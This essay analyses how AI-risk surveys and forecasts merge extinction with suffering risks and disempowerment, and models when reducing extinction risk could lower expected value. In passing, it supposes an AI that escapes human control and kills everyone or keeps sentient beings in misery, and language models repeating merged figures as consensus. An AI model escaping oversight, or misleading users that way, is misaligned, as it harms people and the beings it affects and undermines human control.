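# How merging suffering risks with extinction distorts priorities in AI risk

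## Extinction, suffering risks and existential catastrophe

Debate about the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually focuses on whether humanity will survive. Deciding how to respond to those dangers also requires asking what kind of life a surviving civilisation would contain and what, if anything, would come after humans if they died out. Three possible futures illustrate why. In the empty future, AI systems that feel nothing wipe out humans and animals and carry on without them, leaving no sentient life (life that can feel pleasure or pain). In the flourishing future, humans keep control of AI and build a civilisation that lasts for millions of years, in which nearly everyone lives well. In the suffering future, a civilisation of the same size lasts just as long, but vast numbers of its members are minds in constant distress, perhaps digital ones that nobody thought to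 check for feelings.

If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent probability to "an outcome at least as bad as extinction", wording close to that of some expert surveys, the figure is a merged probability, which covers extinction and other very bad outcomes without showing how much belongs to each. Futures full of suffering might account for one of the twenty percentage points, in which case the forecast is mostly about good lives that never happen, or for nineteen, in which case it is mostly about terrible lives that do. A government or foundation deciding what to fund would want to know which, because a measure that keeps humans alive does little by itself to help minds that suffer in a world where humans survive.

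### Extinction and the wider category around it

Extinction means that all humans die and leave no human descendants. The term applies whether or not AI systems survive, and whether or not they feel anything. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe.

The wider category, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Terminal" covered more than death from the start, since Bostrom's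 examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement. Some critics have read him more narrowly. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that his grid demotes mass suffering across the planet whenever it stops short of extinction. The objection is fair only for suffering that ends, since Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could recover from it.

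Bostrom's scheme had a place for bad survival but no category worse than "terminal". He noticed this gap more than once but did not fill it. In one of his 2002 scenarios, a single uploaded human mind (a mind copied from a brain into a computer) takes over the world, and he remarks in brackets that a world built to its preferences might be "worse than worthless". He also concedes that counting sudden extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than being dead.

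Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, graded severity in three steps, imperceptible, endurable and crushing, where "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A footnote adds that one could extend the axis to "hellish severity", for states much worse than death, and then leaves the possibility unexplored. The same paper divides existential risk into four classes:

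- human extinction before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power it could feasibly have;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives and never gets that far;
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed";
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good order and later loses everything.

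The suffering future presumably belongs under flawed realisation. But "dismally" in Bostrom's definition means that a future realises only a small part of the value it could have had, so a mediocre civilisation qualifies as well as a hellish one. So does a world of machines without consciousness, which Bostrom lists as an example. (By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so machines can continue humanity after the last human has died.) The empty future and the suffering future can therefore belong to the same class. Bostrom describes the classes other than extinction as "of comparable seriousness" to it. His rule of thumb for altruists, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, so it gives no reason to prefer one such catastrophe to another.

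Bostrom's maxipok principle is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He thought this mattered more than distinguishing between catastrophes because so much could be lost in any of them. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the future could hold at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, and far more if civilisation spreads into space. But a future that large could also contain 10^16 terrible lives. Bostrom did not present maxipok as an absolute principle, and he acknowledged that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one.

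In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers counting as existential any event that is close to as bad as premature human extinction, "or worse". She measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that immediate and painless extinction would destroy. On that measure, extinction today is a loss of exactly 100 per cent, and a future worse than extinction is a loss of more than 100 per cent. The percentages distinguish the two outcomes, but that distinction is lost if events are classified only by whether they pass the threshold. Greaves also points out that her benchmark presupposes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which some people who give great weight to suffering deny.

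### Where the idea of a suffering risk came from

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far. The concept goes back to the essayist Brian Tomasik, who argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) that space colonisation would probably increase total suffering. He recommended working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, instead of working to make it happen. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term, compared s-risks with existential risks in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works mainly on s-risks. They called Bostrom's definition of existential risk "unfortunate" because it puts vast suffering under the same heading as extinction or failed potential. They thought everyday usage had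 made this worse, because many people used "existential risk" to mean extinction risk and so left the quality of the future out of the discussion altogether.

Max Daniel brought the idea to a wider audience in a talk at a 2017 effective altruism conference. In the text of the talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), he extends Bostrom's classification of risks by scope and severity to include fates worse than death. He says that lifelong torture with no hope of escape is arguably worse than a fatal car crash, and that many people think a battery hen's life is so bad that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence. Daniel calls s-risks the worst existential risks because they rank highest in both scope and severity.

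Daniel then cautions that the worst risk is not necessarily the one to work on, because the choice also depends on how probable the risk is, how tractable it is to prevent, and how many people already work on it. He claims that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction through AI, but gives no figure. He argues that two developments people already expect, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, would be enough to make s-risks possible, even if nobody intended them. This shows that s-risks could come about in ways that are not far-fetched, but it doesn't show that they are about as likely as extinction.

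The talk also uses a toy case to separate the two risks. If engineers could guarantee that a superintelligent AI system shuts down after 1,000 years, they would do little to prevent extinction, since the system could kill everyone in its first week. But they would prevent any suffering that the system might otherwise have kept going for millions of years. By contrast, according to Daniel, disaster shelters may lower the probability of extinction while leaving the course of a surviving civilisation roughly unchanged.

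Daniel's original definition of s-risks compared future suffering with all the suffering in Earth's history. The Center now refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Gloor explained the change in a comment on Michael Aird's post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020). Under the old wording, a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still get occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, and some readers took this to mean that the utopia ought to be prevented. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) still quotes a form of the older definition.

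### Suffering inside a good future

Flourishing, extinction and s-risks can't be ranked in a simple order from best to worst, because an s-risk is defined by how much suffering a future contains, and a future with a great deal of suffering can also contain a great deal else. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. The unhappy beings are only about one in ten billion, but there are enough of them to fill more than 10^15 Earths. Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk but not as an existential risk, since almost all of the future's potential is intact. Daniel's text, in a passage the Center revised in 2019, gives a starker example in which a quarter of the universe is filled with suffering and three quarters with happiness. Whether that is humanity's full potential or a catastrophe depends on one's ethics.

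Aird describes how extinction, suffering risks (s-risks) and existential catastrophe overlap. A stable world dictatorship that keeps billions of people in slavery-like conditions, generation after generation, is both an existential catastrophe and a suffering catastrophe, but not an extinction. Extinction can also involve an s-risk if the AI system that killed everyone then runs huge numbers of detailed simulations containing sentient beings. If extinction instead leaves an empty future, it is an existential catastrophe with no suffering after the last death.

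Introductory accounts tend to oversimplify the relationship between s-risks and extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, treats s-risks in an optional note as a special class of existential risks and contrasts them with extinction risks, which "eliminate experience entirely". Human extinction does that only if nothing sentient outlives humanity. In the simulation case, the suffering happens after humans are gone.

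### Expected value, and a small example

Comparing uncertain futures takes some way of combining how good each one is with how likely it is. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. With outcomes of value v₁, v₂, v₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃.

In this example, the flourishing future has a value of +100, the empty future 0 and the suffering future −100. These values are invented, as are the probabilities in the table, which compares doing nothing with three programmes.

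| | Flourishing | Empty | Suffering | Merged probability of the two bad futures | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 70 |
| Programme A | 85% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 75 |
| Programme B | 85% | 10% | 5% | 15% | 80 |
| Programme C | 80% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 65 |

A and B both lower the merged probability by five points, but B gains twice as much because the flourishing future is twice as far in value from the suffering future as it is from extinction. C halves the probability of extinction, as A does, but makes things worse. A funder who tracks only extinction would rate C as highly as A, while one who tracks the merged probability would see no change and miss the harm.

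The size of the gap depends on the value of −100 assigned to the suffering future. If that future were only slightly worse than the empty one, at −1, B would beat A only slightly. People who worry about s-risks think the real value could be a very large negative number. Gloor (2018) explains why in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, using a thought experiment that applies Bostrom's argument about astronomical numbers of lives to suffering. In 10 per cent of futures, life continues on Earth as it is today, including poverty and factory farms. In another 10 per cent, space colonisation produces suffering on a cosmic scale and little or no happiness. Cutting the probability of the second outcome by one percentage point would prevent more suffering than turning every one of the Earth-bound futures into a paradise.

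### Two ways of weighing happiness and suffering

The symmetric view gives equal amounts of happiness and suffering equal and opposite weight. On this view, a future is worth having if it contains more happiness than suffering. The table above is based on this view.

A suffering-focused view gives more weight to reducing suffering than to creating happiness. Versions range from giving it modestly more weight to giving it absolute priority, and philosophers disagree about the reasons for holding any of them.

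Both views can rank some futures below extinction. Gloor observes that many people who mainly hope to bring about a very good future would agree that some futures, such as those in which most people's lives are hellish, are worse than no future at all. The views differ on how readily a future counts as worse than extinction. For example, a civilisation of astronomical size might have 99 per cent of individuals very well off and 1 per cent suffering greatly. Someone who cares mostly about creating happiness may rank it close to paradise, while someone with a strongly suffering-focused view ranks it well on the way to disaster because the 1 per cent is still an astronomical number of individuals.

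Writers who promote work on s-risks do not claim that the future is bad on balance under every set of values. Althaus and Gloor accept the assumption that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering, plausibly by quite a bit, when the two are weighted equally. For someone who weights them equally, the average future without extinction is therefore better than an empty one, and preventing extinction is generally good.

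The narrower claim that remains is that a scale that treats extinction as the worst outcome can misrank interventions and sometimes count a harmful one as progress. Misranking requires that suffering futures have a real probability and that interventions differ in which bad outcome they prevent. If every programme reduced the probabilities of extinction and of a suffering future in the same proportion, the merged probability would rank them correctly. For a harmful intervention to count as progress, either the futures made possible by preventing extinction must be bad often enough, and severely enough, to outweigh the good ones, or the intervention itself must make surviving futures worse, as programme C does.

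## How one probability comes to cover different outcomes

Whether a forecast distinguishes a future of suffering from extinction depends on the question forecasters were asked. The most quoted figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which polls researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace has led the series since 2016 at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition.

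### Five boxes

For the older of the survey's two risk questions, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, will exist one day. They then divide 100 per cent among five kinds of long-run impact "on humanity". These are "Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", good on balance, roughly neutral, bad on balance, and "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

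Grace published the full spread of the 2022 answers in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). On average, researchers gave a probability of 24 per cent to the best category and 14 per cent to the worst. The median for the worst category was only 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. A very pessimistic minority pulls the average up. In 2022, 9 per cent of respondents put at least half of their probability in the worst category, compared with 3 per cent in 2016.

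Extinction is only an example of an outcome in that category, which has no lower limit. The category therefore covers both the empty future and the suffering future, although in the earlier example they differed in value as much as the flourishing future and the empty one.

The words "on humanity" cause a different problem. Suppose humans thrive for millions of years while running vast numbers of digital minds in constant distress. A respondent who takes the question literally would count that world as "extremely good".

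### Extinction or something similar

In 2022 Grace added a second kind of question, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gets one version at random. The general version covers all future AI advances, while the control version covers only disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2022 the medians were 5 per cent for the general version and 10 per cent for the control version. Both stayed the same in 2023, when a third version, limited to the next 100 years, had a median of 5 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general version in 2023, with a mean of 16.2 per cent and the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent.

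The control version should not have the higher median, because every disaster it covers also counts under the general version. Different people answered the two versions, and Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings. But if a narrower question can produce a higher number, subtracting one answer from another is not a reliable way to estimate the probability of a single outcome.

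The general version groups together worlds that have little in common: the empty future, a future in which AI systems keep humans alive in misery, and arguably one in which humans live comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision. It leaves out a world in which humans thrive but digital minds suffer, because those humans are neither extinct nor disempowered. The control version also leaves out a permanent dictatorship whose AI does exactly what the rulers want.

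So the merged figure may include only part of the probability of a suffering future. The rest would be in the other 95 per cent, which a reader would naturally take to be the probability that things go well. A decision-maker given only the merged figure can't work out either part.

### Grace's check for milder outcomes

Grace noted that the worst of the five boxes, "extremely bad", might include many scenarios less bad than extinction, and she used the new questions to test this. The median answers to those questions were 5 and 10 per cent, close to the 5 per cent for the worst box, so she guessed that much of the probability respondents put in that box was for disasters on the level of extinction.

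This is fairly weak evidence, because the new questions also merge extinction with disempowerment. Two groups can give the same median while one is thinking mostly of extinction and the other mostly of disempowerment. In a later FAQ, Grace says more cautiously that it isn't clear how much probability respondents put on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents described other outcomes in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things.

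AI Impacts doesn't describe a corresponding check for outcomes worse than extinction. The FAQ lists the two kinds of question described above as the ones that mentioned extinction in 2023, and describes the other editions as very similar. One of the full questionnaires could still include a question about a worse fate, but the figures people quote don't come from such a question.

### The edition published in 2026

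Grace's team ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations received a response. On the general version, the mean was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, double the 2023 median. When the team combined all three versions, the 1,489 answers had a mean of 18.2 per cent. Just over half of these researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and about a quarter at least 25 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent.

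Combining the versions also merges different causes and time periods. The doubled median is hard to interpret too. Researchers may now think extinction is more likely, or they may have become more worried about permanent rule by machines without changing their view of extinction. The first change would strengthen the case for work that keeps people alive, while the second would more strongly support work on who or what holds power afterwards.

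Another question in the survey does separate some bad outcomes. Researchers rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Around 70 per cent thought that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. These ratings don't give a separate probability for each outcome, because "concern" mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be.

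Press coverage can lose even more information. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 reported the 2023 result as a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out the disempowerment half of the question. Grace herself warns that this kind of shorthand misleads if many respondents had other catastrophes in mind.

### Counting deaths and dollars

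Other studies define a catastrophe by how much damage it does. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years on a severity scale from negligible to catastrophic. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of a catastrophic outcome. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

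That 21.5 per cent could reflect mostly financial losses or mostly mass death, and extinction is only one of the outcomes it covers. If the two thresholds were equivalent, each death would count for $100,000. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A government could use the results to decide which of the 24 areas to look at first, but not to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a future of suffering.

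The study also came closer than the other surveys to asking about suffering digital minds, because one of its 24 risks was harm to the welfare of AI systems. But none of the ten areas of harm on its severity scale included AI systems as possible victims. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and to adjust it where appropriate. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the framing rather than a judgement about the risk. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main chart of results. The severity scale also did not directly cover harm to animals.

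The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record), has used a much lower threshold. In a survey from May and June 2026, its panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 62 per cent for experts and 70 per cent for superforecasters. Equating $100 billion with 50 deaths implies $2 billion per death, which is 20,000 times the Delphi figure. Nobody meant these thresholds as prices, but the comparison shows that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. The category also covers everything from a serious industrial accident to extinction.

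The Institute has good reason to count deaths and dollars, because it scores its forecasters against what happens and so needs events that an outsider can verify. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, mentions a stricter question from the same institute, about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That threshold excludes the industrial accidents, but a world in which billions of people live out their natural lifespans in slavery would still not count.

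### Extinction alone, or lost value

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, avoids merging by naming only one outcome. Its signatories call for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the statement as a reason to take expert warnings seriously. The statement contains no probability and no mention of suffering. Someone who fears a suffering future more than extinction could still sign it, since a person can want to prevent both. A funder therefore can't tell from the signatures whether the signatories think extinction is the worst outcome or just the one that most people understand.

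Forecasters have also estimated the risk of extinction alone. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, for an estimate of roughly 3 per cent for extinction from AI this century. Kauk adds that superforecasters and subject experts differed by about a factor of ten, so the 3 per cent should not be taken as a consensus. Still, the tournament shows that people can estimate extinction risk separately from other outcomes. The estimate does not distinguish between the futures in which humans survive, so the remaining 97 per cent includes both flourishing and suffering.

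In a 2021 survey with 44 respondents, *existential risk from ai survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked how likely AI was to leave the future worth far less than it could have been. This question has a clear advantage over the AI Impacts questions because the value of the future can include what happens to animals and digital minds. But it combines even more outcomes, since dull, empty and hellish futures would all count.

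One commenter on Bensinger's results ranked them about fourth highest among some fifteen estimates of the risk. That ranking is meaningful only if all the estimates cover the same outcomes. Even if two forecasters agree about everything, one's estimate of the chance of lost value should be higher than the other's estimate of the chance of extinction.

### Opinion polls and language models

Some surveys ask researchers what they want instead of what they expect. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view out of concern about extinction, mass unemployment or the treatment of digital minds, so the result gives a regulator some idea of the support for a slowdown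 but not of which outcome the slowdown should prevent. The answers also seem to depend on the question. In the AI Impacts survey from December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34 per cent of researchers said a slower global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34 per cent said a faster one would.

The joint question about extinction and disempowerment has spread beyond the AI Impacts surveys. Leaders in AI safety answered a close variant in February 2026, and that November Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the question in its original wording. Each model gave a probability, a 90 per cent interval and a short explanation. The median probability was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among the human researchers.

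This agreement adds little evidence about the risk. Kauk says the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the models have picked up a merged figure from their training data, they will repeat it to users as though everyone agreed on it, and users will know even less about what it covers.

Kauk did add a follow-up question, in which the models chose the most likely cause from four options. In 88 per cent of answers they chose loss of control over AI. But loss of control can lead to different outcomes, and a question about the outcome would have been just as easy to ask. An AI system that escapes human control might kill everyone and feel nothing, or it might keep vast numbers of sentient beings in misery.

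### Why broad wording can be reasonable

Grace includes disempowerment because she wants to know about scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. Under a strict extinction question, a world with a few thousand survivors in permanent captivity would count as a success. She also argues that the distinction between extinction and disempowerment doesn't matter for many purposes. That is right for finding out whether AI researchers take the danger seriously, and one of her stated aims was to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

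The broad question works well for this purpose. The survey invitation doesn't mention risk, and researchers who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 per cent median in 2023 as everyone else. Grace calls the results rough estimates and doesn't offer them as a basis for dividing up a budget. She says they are often a better reason to investigate further than to act on the exact numbers.

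Broad questions are probably easier to answer too. A researcher may think that AI could go terribly wrong without having any view on whether digital minds would suffer afterwards. Splitting the question would also produce smaller probabilities, which are known to be sensitive to format. Grace discusses an experiment in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when they answered in the usual way. She doubts the effect would hold up widely, since she knows of only one time it has appeared.

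These are good reasons to keep the existing questions, but they don't count against adding new ones. Grace keeps the old wording so that she can compare results over time, and she has added questions without losing that comparison. She shows most questions to only a fraction of respondents, so two more would take little of anyone's time.

### Two questions that would separate the outcomes

The first new question would cover extinction alone, and the second would cover suffering whether or not humans survive:

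1. What is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans, leaving no human descendants?
2. What is the probability that most sentient beings in the long-run future, including any AI systems that can feel, have lives with more suffering than happiness, (a) if humans survive and (b) if AI causes their extinction?

Suppose a researcher answers 8 per cent to the first question, 5 per cent to 2a and 10 per cent to 2b. Leaving aside extinction from other causes, humans survive in 92 per cent of futures, and 5 per cent of those are suffering futures, which is 4.6 per cent of all futures. Humans die out in the other 8 per cent. These consist of suffering futures without humans (0.8 per cent of all futures) and futures in which what follows is not mostly suffering (7.2 per cent). The answer to 2a is also an estimate of the bad share, the probability that the future goes very badly given that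 humanity survives.

The word "most" in the second question might not suit people with a strongly suffering-focused view, who may care a great deal even if only one being in a hundred suffers. Since the AI Impacts surveys already assign different versions at random, some respondents could get "most" and others "at least one in a hundred". Half of each group could answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". If the two formats gave very different results, funders would at least know not to rely on either.

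## The arithmetic of a sign reversal

If researchers answered separate questions about extinction and suffering, a funder would still need a way to combine the two probabilities. A small model is enough to do this and to locate the sign reversal, the point at which lowering the probability of extinction changes from good to bad in expectation. The numbers used in the model are illustrative, not forecasts.

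### Splitting survival in two

The simplest model of this kind is V = (1 − R)A, where V is the expected value of the future, R is the total risk of extinction and A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in calling it the trivial model. People who use it assume that A is positive, and often that it is immense. The assumption that A is positive guarantees that lowering R increases V.

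To allow the value of survival to be positive or negative, we can divide survival into good and bad futures. Let e be the probability of extinction, which we give a value of 0. This assumes that nothing AI systems or other beings do after humans are gone counts as good or bad, which is a strong assumption for extinction caused by AI. If humanity survives, the future is good with probability 1 − q and bad with probability q, the bad share. A good future is worth g. A bad future contains an amount of suffering s and is worth −ws, where the suffering weight, w, is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. On the symmetric view, w is 1. Choosing w requires an ethical judgment that isn't part of the arithmetic.

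The average value of survival is (1 − q)g − qws. Multiplying by the probability of survival gives

V = (1 − e)[(1 − q)g − qws].

Suppose e is 10 per cent, q is 2 per cent, and g and s are both 100. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 100 end in extinction, 882 are good and 18 are bad. At w = 1 the expected value is 88.2 − 1.8 = 86.4. At w = 10 the bad futures count for ten times as much, and the expected value drops to 70.2. At w = 100 it is −91.8. Someone who uses w = 100 would therefore think humanity's future worse than nothing, even if they agreed on every probability with someone who uses w = 1.

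### The break-even share

Lowering e moves probability from extinction, which is worth 0, to survival. That helps only if survival is worth more than 0 on average:

(1 − q)g > qws

g > q(g + ws)

q < g/(g + ws).

The right-hand side of the last line is the break-even share, q*. When g and s are equal, it is 1/(1 + w). The table also shows how expected value changes when an intervention cuts e from 10 to 8 per cent and leaves q at 2 per cent.

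| Suffering weight (w) | Break-even share (q*) | Expected value at e = 10% | Expected value at e = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 70.2 | 71.8 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −91.8 | −93.8 |

In the bottom row, preventing extinction does harm even though 98 per cent of surviving futures are good. With a weight of 100, it does good only if fewer than about 1 per cent of surviving futures are bad, and here 2 per cent are.

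Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk "hinges largely" on how valuable the future would be if humanity survives. He adds that even people who are confident the future is good need to know how good, because that determines how much to spend on survival compared with other things.

The formula for q* depends on w and s only through the ratio ws/g. Someone with a symmetric view who expects bad futures to contain ten times as much suffering as good futures contain happiness therefore has the same break-even share, 9.1 per cent, as someone with a weight of 10 who expects equal amounts. Such a difference might arise because good and bad civilisations last for different lengths of time. In one of Sittler's models, a civilisation with a constant extinction risk of 1 per cent per century lasts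 99 centuries on average. Suppose a free and happy civilisation faces that risk, while a repressive and miserable one controls dangerous technology so tightly that its risk is 0.1 per cent, which gives it an average of 999 centuries. If a miserable century is as bad as a happy century is good, the symmetric break-even share falls from 50 to about 9 per cent. If misery instead made civilisations collapse sooner, the share would rise above 50 per cent.

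*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives a much more extreme version. Some people think there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that a hundred billion happy people living in peace on an unspoilt Earth would come close to it. A similar limit on badness is much harder to believe in, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems ten times as bad, or at least far worse. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and on this view the worst possible use of them would be more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best future is above it. Survival would then be bad in expectation if that worst case had a probability of more than one in 10^22.

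*Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a difficulty for theories with an upper limit on value, and does not recommend acting on it. In the model, it corresponds to keeping g fixed while s grows, which shrinks q* towards zero even at w = 1 and makes the sign depend on a probability that nobody could estimate.

A lot can be at stake even close to the break-even share. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kruus (2025) starts with someone so ignorant of the far future that good and bad outcomes of equal size look equally likely. The expected value of the long-term future is then zero, as it is in the model at w = 1 and q = 50 per cent. He then asks how far the odds must tilt before a $250 billion programme against biological risks beats the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. Because he assumes 10^16 future years of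 life, a 50.1 per cent probability that the future is good on balance is enough on four of six cost estimates. Kruus takes this as a sign that the case for reducing such risks is quite robust. But the same calculation at 49.9 per cent would show harm on about the same scale. At w = 10, the probability of a good future would have to be above 90.9 per cent for survival to have positive expected value.

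### Interventions that also change the bad share

An intervention may make extinction less likely and also affect what sort of future humanity survives into. To see how much of a change for the worse it can cause before it stops being worthwhile, rewrite the average value of survival as g − q(g + ws), which equals (g + ws)(q* − q). The model becomes

V = (1 − e)(g + ws)(q* − q).

Now let the intervention lower e by d and raise q by x. It breaks even when the expected value afterwards equals the expected value before. The factor (g + ws) appears on both sides and cancels:

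(1 − e + d)(q* − q − x) = (1 − e)(q* − q).

Solving for x gives the largest harmless rise in the bad share:

x* = d(q* − q)/(1 − e + d).

Suppose an intervention lowers e by two percentage points from the same starting point, where e is 10 per cent and q is 2 per cent. At w = 1, x* is 0.02 × 0.48/0.92, or 1.04 points, so the bad share could rise from 2 to about 3 per cent before the intervention did net harm. At w = 10, x* is 0.15 points. At w = 100, x* is negative because survival is already bad on average, and the intervention has to lower the bad share by about 0.02 points to break even.

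Suppose the actual rise is half a point, from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Expected value goes up by 1.0 at w = 1 and down by 3.5 at w = 10. The gain comes only from the two futures in a hundred in which the intervention prevents extinction, while the higher bad share applies to all 92 in which humans survive. A funder who checks only whether the future is worth having will miss the loss at w = 10, because 2.5 per cent is well below the break-even share of 9.1 per cent and survival is still much better than extinction.

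The same thing can happen without any suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If an untroubled future is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, still favours the government. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a real government would have to guess at the figure.

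Other interventions don't change the futures in which humans would have survived anyway. The bad share then changes only because the rescued futures differ from the rest. In this case, the condition x < x* simplifies, and preventing extinction helps if the bad share among the rescued futures is below q*, regardless of the average over all surviving futures.

The rescued futures may be worse than average. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as S × F, where S is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best feasible future. In one example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. F averages 10 per cent. But if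 someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world is the badly run one, so the expected F of a rescued world is only 1.9 per cent.

Forethought uses the example to show that preventing catastrophe may be worth a fifth of what it seems. A small change to the example reverses the sign. If F is −2 per cent in the badly run world, the average is still 8.5 per cent, but a rescued world has an expected F of about −1 per cent. It is uncertain whether rescued worlds are worse, and Forethought itself gives a reason they might not be. The conditions that make an AI takeover more likely might also make it possible to create more value with the same computing power.

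### Three programmes with the same merged probability

The opening example used five-point changes in probability, but the model can show more generally what a merged probability hides. The starting point is again e = 10 per cent and q = 2 per cent, with g and s at 100. Programme A turns one percentage point of extinction into good survival. Programme B turns one point of bad survival into good survival. Programme C turns two points of extinction into one point of good survival and one of bad.

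| | Extinction | Bad survival | Merged probability | Change in value, w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 1.8% | 11.8% | – | – | – |
| A | 9% | 1.8% | 10.8% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% | +2 | +11 | +101 |
| C | 8% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 0 | −9 | −99 |

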